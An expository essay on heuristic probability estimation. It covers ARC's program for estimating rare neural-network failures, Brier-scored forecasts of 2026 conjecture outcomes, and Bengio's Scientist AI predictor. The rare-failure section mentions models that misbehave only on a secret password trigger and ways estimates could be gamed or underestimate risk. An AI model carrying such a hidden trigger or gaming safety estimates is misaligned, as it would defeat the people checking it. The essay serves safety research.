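Suppose we want to estimate how many primes x below a million have x + 2 also prime. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 13.8.

If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability 1/(ln x)². Using the value at a million for every x up to a million gives 1,000,000/190.9, or about 5,239 pairs. Primes are more common among smaller numbers, so adding up 1/(ln x)² over the whole range raises the estimate to about 6,247.

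The two events are not independent. A prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers the chance. Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 both avoid it only if x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by (1/3) / (4/9) = 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it approaches 1 for larger primes. Together, all the factors multiply the estimate by about 1.32.

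| Method | Pairs below a million |
|---|---|
| Independence, with the density at a million throughout | 5,239 |
| Independence, with the density at each x | 6,247 |
| The same, corrected for shared divisors | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The corrected estimate is within 1% of the truth, although nobody had to find a single twin prime to produce it.

The same method fails for pairs of primes x and x + 1. It again predicts about 6,247 pairs below a million, and it gives probability 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many. The only pair is 2 and 3, because one of the two numbers is always even, but the estimate doesn't reflect this until someone notices it. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for an estimate to be wrong. The method's probabilities allow for chance, such as an unusually large number of twin primes in a short interval, but not for a relation that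 nobody has noticed yet.

Such a relation can be hard to find. Fermat's last theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. If nth powers were scattered at random with their actual density, there would be a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4, and further considerations lower this to between 1.4% and 2.3%. For cubes, however, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, about three of them among numbers up to a million, but there are none. A formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all.

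Number theorists have developed some of these arguments into detailed theories. In the early 1980s, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra studied class groups, the finite groups that measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. For systems built from the square root of a negative number, tables showed that the size of the class group is a multiple of 3 more than a third of the time. Cohen and Lenstra assumed that, leaving aside the prime 2, each possible group occurs with a frequency inversely proportional to its number of symmetries. Their assumption predicts a figure of about 44%, which fits the tables much better than one third.

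### From a habit to a program

Mathematicians judge informally which of these arguments to accept. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit. They want exact rules for such arguments, like the rules that formal systems provide for proofs. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, much as a proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and return a best guess at the expression's value. It would have to give an answer even with no arguments, and it would not need to find arguments itself.

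*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit is 4.5 on average, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is the exact sum, 78.

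The 2022 paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles its estimate.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0, whatever other arguments there are.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
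- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of X × Y is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are still informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator that had all six.

### One estimate, step by step

The test case is a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into one output bit. The task is to estimate how often the output is 1 when the inputs are random. The simplest algorithm goes through the gates in order and treats the inputs to each gate as independent.

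An example circuit has input bits a, b and c. Gate D outputs 1 if a and c differ. Gate E outputs 1 if D is 1 and at least one of a and b is 1. Gate F outputs 1 if D is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if E and F differ.

1. Each input is 1 with probability 1/2, so D is also 1 with probability 1/2.
2. "At least one of a and b" has probability 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and so does "at least one of b and c".
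3. E and F each get 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
4. E and F differ with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

The true value is 2/8, because only two of the eight possible inputs give an output of 1. Christiano and colleagues' example has the same figures. The error comes from step 4, since E and F both depend on D.

Someone might now point out that the output can be 1 only if D is 1, and that it is then 1 exactly when only one of the two "at least one" conditions is true. Treating those conditions as independent gives 1/2 × (3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4) = 3/16, or about 0.19. They might add that when D is 1, exactly one of a and c is 1, so the two conditions differ exactly when b is 0. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which is correct.

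An estimator should make such revisions for any circuit and any combination of arguments. ARC's main candidate in 2022 was cumulant propagation, which handles circuits that add and multiply real numbers. It tracks cumulants, which include each gate's mean, the covariances between pairs of gates (how much they vary together), and similar measures for larger groups. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the algorithm sets all the others to 0.

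This algorithm satisfies everything on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If nobody has worked out the covariance of X and Z, the algorithm sets it to 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. Here a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. For larger groups of variables, the researchers know of no efficient way to find guesses that avoid such negative estimates.

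Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), contains an estimator for Boolean circuits that treats arguments as linear constraints on the probabilities. It respects proofs and its estimates add up correctly, but it has many drawbacks.

### Errors that nobody could have predicted

The 2024 paper adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. After seeing that the first digit in the sum is 5, the estimator gives 90.5. Its prediction of what it will estimate after also seeing the second digit should be 90.5 too, because if that prediction were higher, the current estimate should already have been higher. Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, since their current prices match the average of their possible later prices.

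A stronger version, error orthogonality, requires the error in one estimate to be uncorrelated with any other estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. If an estimator tended to underestimate Y whenever its estimate of X was high, it could reduce its error by adding a small multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate.

These requirements are hard to use in a search for an estimator. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special rule for questions about the estimator's own output, without changing its other estimates. The researchers therefore tried a more concrete condition they call accuracy. Over a specified distribution of similar problems, the estimator's errors must average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors.

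They tested this on the permanent of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For the table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 10. This calculation takes far too long for large tables. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that, even if every entry is 0 or 1, finding the permanent is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check.

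Different presumptions of independence give different estimates. Multiplying the row averages by the number of choices gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12. Using the column averages instead gives 1.5 × 3.5 × 2 = 10.5, and using the average of the whole table gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 12.5. A natural way to combine these estimates is 12 × 10.5 / 12.5 = 10.08, which is very close to the true value. But combinations that multiply estimates like this fail the accuracy condition. Linear regression satisfies it, but gives negative estimates for some tables whose entries are all positive. For another test problem, the researchers proved that finding an exactly accurate linear combination can be as hard as finding a permanent. They concluded that the accuracy approach was unlikely to succeed.

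### Do surprising facts always have reasons?

The programme assumes that when an estimate is badly wrong, someone could in principle point out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of pi turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

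Mathematicians have found explanations for similar surprises. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so if primes and their powers together split evenly between the two remainders, the primes alone must leave remainder 3 more often. According to Christiano and colleagues, mathematicians probably took many decades to find this explanation.

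In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned the idea into a conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also does. About a thousand should therefore do so, and the probability that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. This estimate is based on treating a random reversible circuit as a random shuffle of its inputs, an approximation that rests on a separate conjecture. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since its outputs for these inputs end in ten ones.

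The conjecture is that some fast checking program can recognise every such reason. For each circuit with the property, a short piece of advice would make the program accept the circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no advice would work. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle with quickly checkable solutions has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. The 99% version allows the program to accept a few circuits that lack the property, just as a reasonable heuristic argument can be wrong. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a further assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

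Alignment Research Center researchers think that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out every accidental exception. If it is false, they say they may lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in their sense and change their research direction.

### Failures too rare to see

ARC wants estimators mainly for neural networks. Developers usually judge a network by running it on many examples, which doesn't work for very rare failures. If a network produces a dangerous output once in a hundred million inputs, a million tests will probably miss it. But a widely used system may receive a hundred million inputs in a day. An attacker or a change in how people use the system could also make the dangerous inputs much more common.

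Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate such probabilities in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. For each model and kind of input, they picked 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They took the true values from about 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each method only 65,536. With that many runs, plain sampling would usually fail to produce even the most common of these events.

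Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change. If a trigger word appears in one input in ten million, we can sample from a distribution where it appears in one in a hundred and weight each appearance by 1/100,000. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other explores whole inputs by a random walk, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

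The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each input, and fits a bell curve to these gaps. The more elaborate one splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and presumes that they are independent. It then pairs each of the 65,536 observed values of one part with each observed value of the other, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of these states that would produce the target token.

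Wu and Hilton scored the methods with a rule that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of about 6.7 points, and one ten times too high about 1.4. Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, so the result isn't a clear success for the presumption of independence. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, a weakness that the experiment did not emphasise. If a model misbehaved only on a secret forty-character password, the search would almost certainly miss it and the estimate would be zero. Extrapolation doesn't need to find the password, though nobody has shown that it would give a good estimate there.

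Three papers from 2026 improve on plain sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports estimates for outputs orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling can reach. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, six steps that each have a conditional probability of one in ten give a probability of one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* shifts sampling effort, while the model is still writing, towards partial answers that look likely to lead to the rare output. These methods need some measure of how close an answer is to the bad outcome, and a failure that comes without warning provides no such measure.

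### An estimate without any samples

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure, at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this goal, the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, an algorithm that analyses structure can match sampling on any quantity that sampling can estimate.

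*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieved the goal for a simple case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to every result. The weights were random, but the algorithm had to estimate the average output of each particular network. It uses a refined form of cumulant propagation. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, it calculates approximate means, covariances and higher cumulants for each layer in turn, without running the network on any input.

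Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm is faster than sampling at high accuracy by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial functions between the layers, and they tested more common functions experimentally. In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

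They also estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the typical error was under 30%. For events almost a hundred times rarer, the algorithm still beat every alternative they tried.

None of this applies yet to trained networks, whose weights are far from random. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees weaken as soon as the weights start to change. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and predicts that the next step will be much harder. Current language models have billions of parameters, but the center's *AlgZoo* says that matching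 the performance of sampling on even one trained model with 432 parameters would be a major research breakthrough.

### How far to trust an estimate

Unlike the validity of a proof, a heuristic estimate depends on which arguments someone chose to present. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, half of them +1 and half −1, in no obvious pattern. The estimate starts at the correct value, 0. Someone who calculates only the positive terms can raise it to 50 without presenting anything false, much as Demski's troll shifts probabilities by presenting selected theorems.

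Letting an opponent reply doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues describe an infinite sum in which a third of the terms have a numerator of 2 and the rest have −1, with denominators that grow so that the total is finite. If the two sides take turns, with the side arguing for a high total revealing a 2 each time and the other side only a −1, the estimate grows without limit. In another example, the quantity provably lies between −1 and 1, but selected arguments can move the estimate back and forth across nearly the whole range forever.

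The researchers reply that the estimate is a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead, and that these failures seem to affect only badly behaved quantities. They admit that if the problem were general, it would call the whole project into question. The reply is less reassuring for AI safety, where a company that wants to release a system might also supply the arguments. A regulator would have to know how the company searched for them.

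The lack of an estimator with all six properties may matter less than it did in 2022. An algorithm that predicts rare failures well is useful even if it sometimes violates one of them, and researchers can measure its errors on events that are just common enough to check by brute force. But accuracy on those events doesn't guarantee accuracy on much rarer ones, which may have different causes.

A more basic limitation is that an estimate does not bound the true probability. Suppose a system causes harm only if two safeguards both fail, and each fails with probability one in a thousand. If we presume the failures are independent, we estimate the chance of harm at one in a million. If we can prove only the two separate figures, we can guarantee only that the chance of harm is at most one in a thousand, because the same fault might disable both safeguards. Even plain sampling provides something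 firmer than an extrapolated figure of one in a billion, which comes without a margin of error. If 65,536 random tests produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 46 in a million.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that proofs about large networks may be out of reach, and that an estimate can be useful without being certain. Because the new algorithms show how the estimate changes with each weight, developers could train a network to lower its estimated chance of a disaster, even if the training data contained no disasters. But training against an imperfect estimate could also favour networks whose risks are underestimated. The method also needs a formal definition of a disaster and of the inputs the system will meet. *Competing with sampling* treats the detection of catastrophic outputs as a separate problem. An estimate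 of this kind could therefore support a credence in the safety sentence, but a safety case that needs a proven limit would require another method.

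## How probabilities given to mathematical conjectures have turned out

Mathematicians judge how likely unproved statements are to be true when deciding which ones to try to prove. Gowers (2023) considers these judgements essential to any efficient search for proofs. If someone publishes such a judgement and the statement is later proved or refuted, we can score the judgement like a weather forecast. Several famous conjectures were proved or refuted in 2026.

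### Scoring a credence

The Brier score, the measure of error from Joyce's accuracy argument, is the squared difference between a credence and the statement's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The score for several forecasts is the average of their scores.

| Credence | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|
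| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Under this rule, people get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who is 80% sure expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if they report 0.8, and 0.20 if they report 1 or 0.6.

### Two decades of opinion on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't (P ≠ NP). William Gasarch has polled them three times. For the first poll, he posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists (Gasarch 2002). He reported the second in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch 2012) and the third in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch 2019).

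| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% |

The last column hardly changes, so most of the rise from 61% to 88% of all respondents comes from people who used to answer "don't know" or something similar. Gasarch suspects that people felt obliged to tick one of the two boxes on the online form he used in 2019. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, instead takes the rise as growing confidence.

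Lipton also repeats the poll's figures for the share choosing P ≠ NP, 99% of experts and 87% of everyone else, but these can't both describe the same 124 people. A share of 99% requires at least 67 experts, with only one choosing P = NP. The remaining respondents, 57 at most, would then include 14 of the 15 who chose P = NP, so at least a quarter or so of them would have chosen it, rather than the 13% implied by the poll's figure.

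The share of votes for an answer also doesn't measure how confident the voters are in it. If every respondent were 70% sure that P ≠ NP, all of them would vote for it and the poll would show 100%.

Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, gave probabilities for several conjectures in a 2018 paper, "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports that he put only 80% on P ≠ NP, and notes that such odds are scarce for other problems. Fortnow discussed two more of his estimates in Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018). Williams gave a 50% chance that two classes of shallow circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equally powerful, and an 80% chance that NEXP = coNEXP, which would give every easily described tautology a short proof. In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, he called his numbers "nothing too rigorous" and said he cared more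 about their order.

Williams gave P = NP a 20% chance, which Fortnow thought was nearly 20 points too high. If P ≠ NP, Williams's squared error will be 0.04 and Fortnow's almost 0; if P = NP, they will be 0.64 and almost 1. The problem is still open, and none of the results described below settles the other two questions either.

The polls also asked when someone would settle P versus NP, and some of those forecasts can already be scored. In 2002, five of the 100 respondents chose a date before 2010 and another twelve chose the 2010s. If we treat these shares as the group's probabilities, its forecast for the end of 2009 scores 0.05² = 0.0025, and its forecast for the end of 2019 scores 0.17² = 0.0289. In 2012, only two of 152 people chose the 2010s, for a score of about 0.0002. These scores are excellent, but answering "not yet" to every deadline would have earned a perfect score so far.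 In the 2019 poll, 26 people chose the 2020s. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises against expecting AI to settle the problem soon.

### One out of four

The best record to score is a note that Gasarch wrote in about 2024 and published in November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). It states his belief in three conjectures about how long certain calculations must take:

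- 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no method lowers the exponent below 2.
- All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps, and the conjecture was that no method lowers the exponent below 3.
- 3-SAT asks whether some way of marking n variables true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above 0.

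The 3SUM, APSP and ETH conjectures were all refuted in October 2026. Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, using an idea from an Anthropic model, solved 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995. OpenAI then refuted ETH with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes ETH, with an algorithm that counts the solutions as well.

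Gasarch did better on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations that each link two unknowns. The conjecture is that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is as hard as solving any puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly. OpenAI proved it in October 2026, and Gasarch scored himself "1-for-4".

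He gave no probabilities, but we can calculate how he would have scored at any level of confidence. If he had assigned the same probability p to all four conjectures, the three false ones would score p² each and the true one would score (1 − p)².

| Credence in each | Three false conjectures | One true conjecture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
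| 0.8 | 3 × 0.64 = 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0 | 0.75 |

At every credence above one half, he would have done better by tossing a coin.

The score also depends on which question we pick. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls predicting in 2006 that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture would come by 2011, in 2016 that it would come by 2026, and in early 2026 that it would come by 2046. Scored as certainties, these predictions get 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.33. But he admits that in January 2026 he expected to wait another ten to twenty years. If he had put 95% on "no proof this year", he would have scored 0.90. He had not expected to live to see some of the other results, including the proof that it takes at least six colours to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different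 colours (Gasarch, 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*).

### Doubters and believers

Williams did better on the strong version of ETH, known as SETH, which allows conditions with more than three variables. Under SETH, as the conditions get longer, the time needed approaches the 2ⁿ steps of trying everything. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refuted SETH, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Before that, Williams told Peterman in an interview in *MIT Complexity Theorist* that he was on the record as not believing SETH. Any credence below one half scores less than 0.25 here, and a credence of 0.2 would score 0.04.

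He may not have meant this purely as a forecast. He told Peterman that whether SETH was true was almost irrelevant to him, because assuming it was false gave him good ideas. He also recalled that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose SETH, deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in SETH or the Unique Games Conjecture, but that a disproof was unlikely "in the near future". SETH was refuted ten years later, but his prediction can't be scored because he didn't say how long he meant by "the near future".

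Opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture was more divided. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, never doubted it, although many of her colleagues did. An anonymous reader of Fortnow's 2018 post reported moving from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true" after a partial result by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra. If those phrases mean probabilities of 0.5 and 0.95, the reader's score improved from 0.25 to 0.0025.

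Three other big results of 2026 went the way believers had expected. OpenAI proved L = BPL, so a computer with very little memory gains no extra power from random numbers. The report on the 2019 poll had raised the possibility that a weaker version, L = RL, was false, because it seemed harder to prove than it had ten years earlier. The corresponding question for fast computation, whether P = BPP, is still open. Gasarch (2019), in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll*, remembers that most of the field expected the answer "no" in 1985 and later switched to "yes". One of those two views must be wrong, even though each had strong support.

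In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson wrote that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The result means that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in n. Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* had used a closely related conjecture of Leslie Valiant's to argue against giving P versus NP even odds. The Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, was also proved in November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A credence of 0.99 in either statement would get a Brier score of 0.0001.

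### Which conjectures get settled

The three hardness beliefs may look worse than they were, because a false hardness conjecture is usually much easier to settle than a true one. One fast algorithm is enough to refute a false conjecture, but proving a true one requires ruling out every possible fast algorithm. A proof of ETH would also have settled P versus NP.

Gasarch's 2019 poll asked people who believed P ≠ NP whether they would change their minds if three eminent theorists told them that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of 89 people, 72 still thought P ≠ NP and 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched, because he was even more sure that a proof of P ≠ NP was far off than that P ≠ NP was true.

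Suppose someone gives ten hardness conjectures a credence of 0.8 each, and exactly eight are true. Their average Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16, which is what an honest forecaster expects. Now suppose researchers find a fast algorithm that refutes one of the two false conjectures, but can't prove any of the others. The only conjecture that anyone can score gets 0.64, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster looks badly calibrated. VP ≠ VNP shows that hardness can sometimes be proved, so the bias toward scoring only false conjectures isn't total.

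The 3SUM and APSP conjectures were also refuted only very narrowly. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7% more than n^1.9992, ignoring constant factors. The Brier score counts the 3SUM conjecture as simply false, although there may still be no algorithm much faster than n². Gasarch suggests a replacement conjecture with an exponent of 1.5, "at least until AI" beats that too.

### Should ETH's failure change other credences?

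Researchers had derived many other hardness results from ETH and SETH, and Fortnow points out that these can still be true. But a consequence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so anyone with a credence of 0.8 in ETH had to give at least 0.8 to everything that followed from it. Now that ETH has been refuted, it no longer supports those results, and each needs its own evidence.

The effect on P versus NP is less obvious. Suppose someone gave 0.2 to P = NP, 0.6 to ETH, and the remaining 0.2 to the case where P ≠ NP but ETH is false. Ruling out ETH would leave two equally likely cases, so the probability of P = NP would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

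That seems far too much, because they learned how ETH failed as well as that it is false. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, and that subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require a vastly faster method for 3-SAT. If a discovery like this was four times as likely in the in-between case as it would be if P = NP, the weights become 0.2 × 1 for P = NP and 0.2 × 4 for the in-between case, and the credence in P = NP goes back to 0.2. The factor of four is a guess, and a different factor would give a different credence.

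### How much four outcomes can show

If Gasarch's three hardness beliefs each had an independent 80% chance of being right, the probability that all three would fail was 0.2³, or 0.8%, and their failure would be strong evidence of overconfidence. If they could only be right or wrong together, the probability was 20%, and their failure would not be very surprising. The true figure is probably somewhere between, because the beliefs were related. The 3SUM and APSP algorithms came out in a single paper, and Gasarch's first reason for all three beliefs was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. He also published the note only after its predictions had gone wrong, and he might not have published it if they had been right.

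The first reason, that decades of searching had found no faster method, is weak if people were unlikely to find one even if it existed. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that no faster method exists should update to 1/(1 + q) after the search fails, where q is the probability that people would fail to find a method that does exist. The new credence is 0.91 if q is 0.1, but only 0.53 if q is 0.9.

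Widespread confidence in a conjecture can also keep people from looking for the evidence that would lower it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American that mathematicians' belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*).

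Larger samples are now possible. According to Aaronson, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved roughly a tenth of them. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) puts the share at under 10%. If someone had asked an AI system for its credence in each conjecture before the attempt, they could now compare its answers with up to 400 outcomes. If a calibrated system gave 400 independent statements a credence of 0.8, the share that were true would typically be within about 2 percentage points of 80%, compared with about 20 points for four statements.

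Such a test would have to record the system's credences before it sees any proofs, since predicting a result it has already seen proved isn't forecasting. The test would also cover only the conjectures the system settled. A system could be well calibrated on those and badly wrong about the other 3,600.

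## Systems that assign probabilities to ordinary-language claims

The conjectures in the previous section have exact truth conditions, but most questions people would ask an AI system do not, including whether a planned action would hurt someone. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to build Scientist AI, a system meant to assign probabilities to claims in English as well as in mathematics and code. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

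*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the mathematics of the Predictor, the central part of the proposed system. The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement and some context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people read its answers, since such a reward could teach it to influence people rather than inform them.

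### From a sentence to a variable

The design starts with a list of statements that each describe a definite property of the world. Each statement is the name of a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is a valid statement, and so is "Yoshua uttered Hello!", but "Hello!" alone is not. "Not" and "and" build more complicated statements from simpler ones.

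These systems take a variable's meaning from its wording, whereas most statistical work takes it from recorded examples. A user can therefore ask about things that nobody has ever observed directly, such as a person's intentions.

The raw material is mostly text, and much of it is false. A process called contextualization would therefore put every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, outputs of programs and proved theorems become factual statements ("X is true"). Everything else, including claims in scientific papers, becomes a communication act ("someone said X"), with the source, place and date attached. Every record is then true, because a communication act records only that someone said X, which is true even if X is false.

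One of Bengio and colleagues' examples comes from the website of the Flat Earth Society. It would pass through the system like this:

1. The raw text is "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²."
2. Contextualization turns it into a record that the society's website made this claim in 2025.
3. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain the record. One of them has to be the claim itself in factual form. Another might be that the society's members share a false belief for social reasons.
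4. The Predictor gives each proposed statement a probability. Training adjusts these probabilities so that they account for the record together with the rest of the data, including measurements of the Earth's motion.
5. A user later asks about the claim in factual form, and the Predictor returns a very low probability.

The website has little effect on the odds of the claim. Suppose they were one to a million beforehand, and the society would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. Publication then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which leaves them close to one to a million. A network trained only to continue text would instead learn how often such sentences appear. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model gives you what a person would say, and that people can be deceptive.

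### The ideal answer

Bengio and colleagues define the right probability with causal models. A causal model is a program that takes any variable, lists the variables that directly influence it, and gives a rule for computing its value from their values and some random bits. For example, whether a street is wet might depend on whether it rained and whether a cleaning lorry passed.

The prior gives every causal model a positive probability, with more for models written as shorter programs. Conditioning on the data gives the posterior, which shifts weight to the models that explain the data best. Suppose there were only two models, with prior weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second made the data ten times as likely as the first did. Their relative weights would become 0.8 and 2, or about 29% and 71% of the total. If the first model gives a statement probability 0.1 and the second gives it 0.6,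 the statement's posterior probability is the weighted average, about 0.46.

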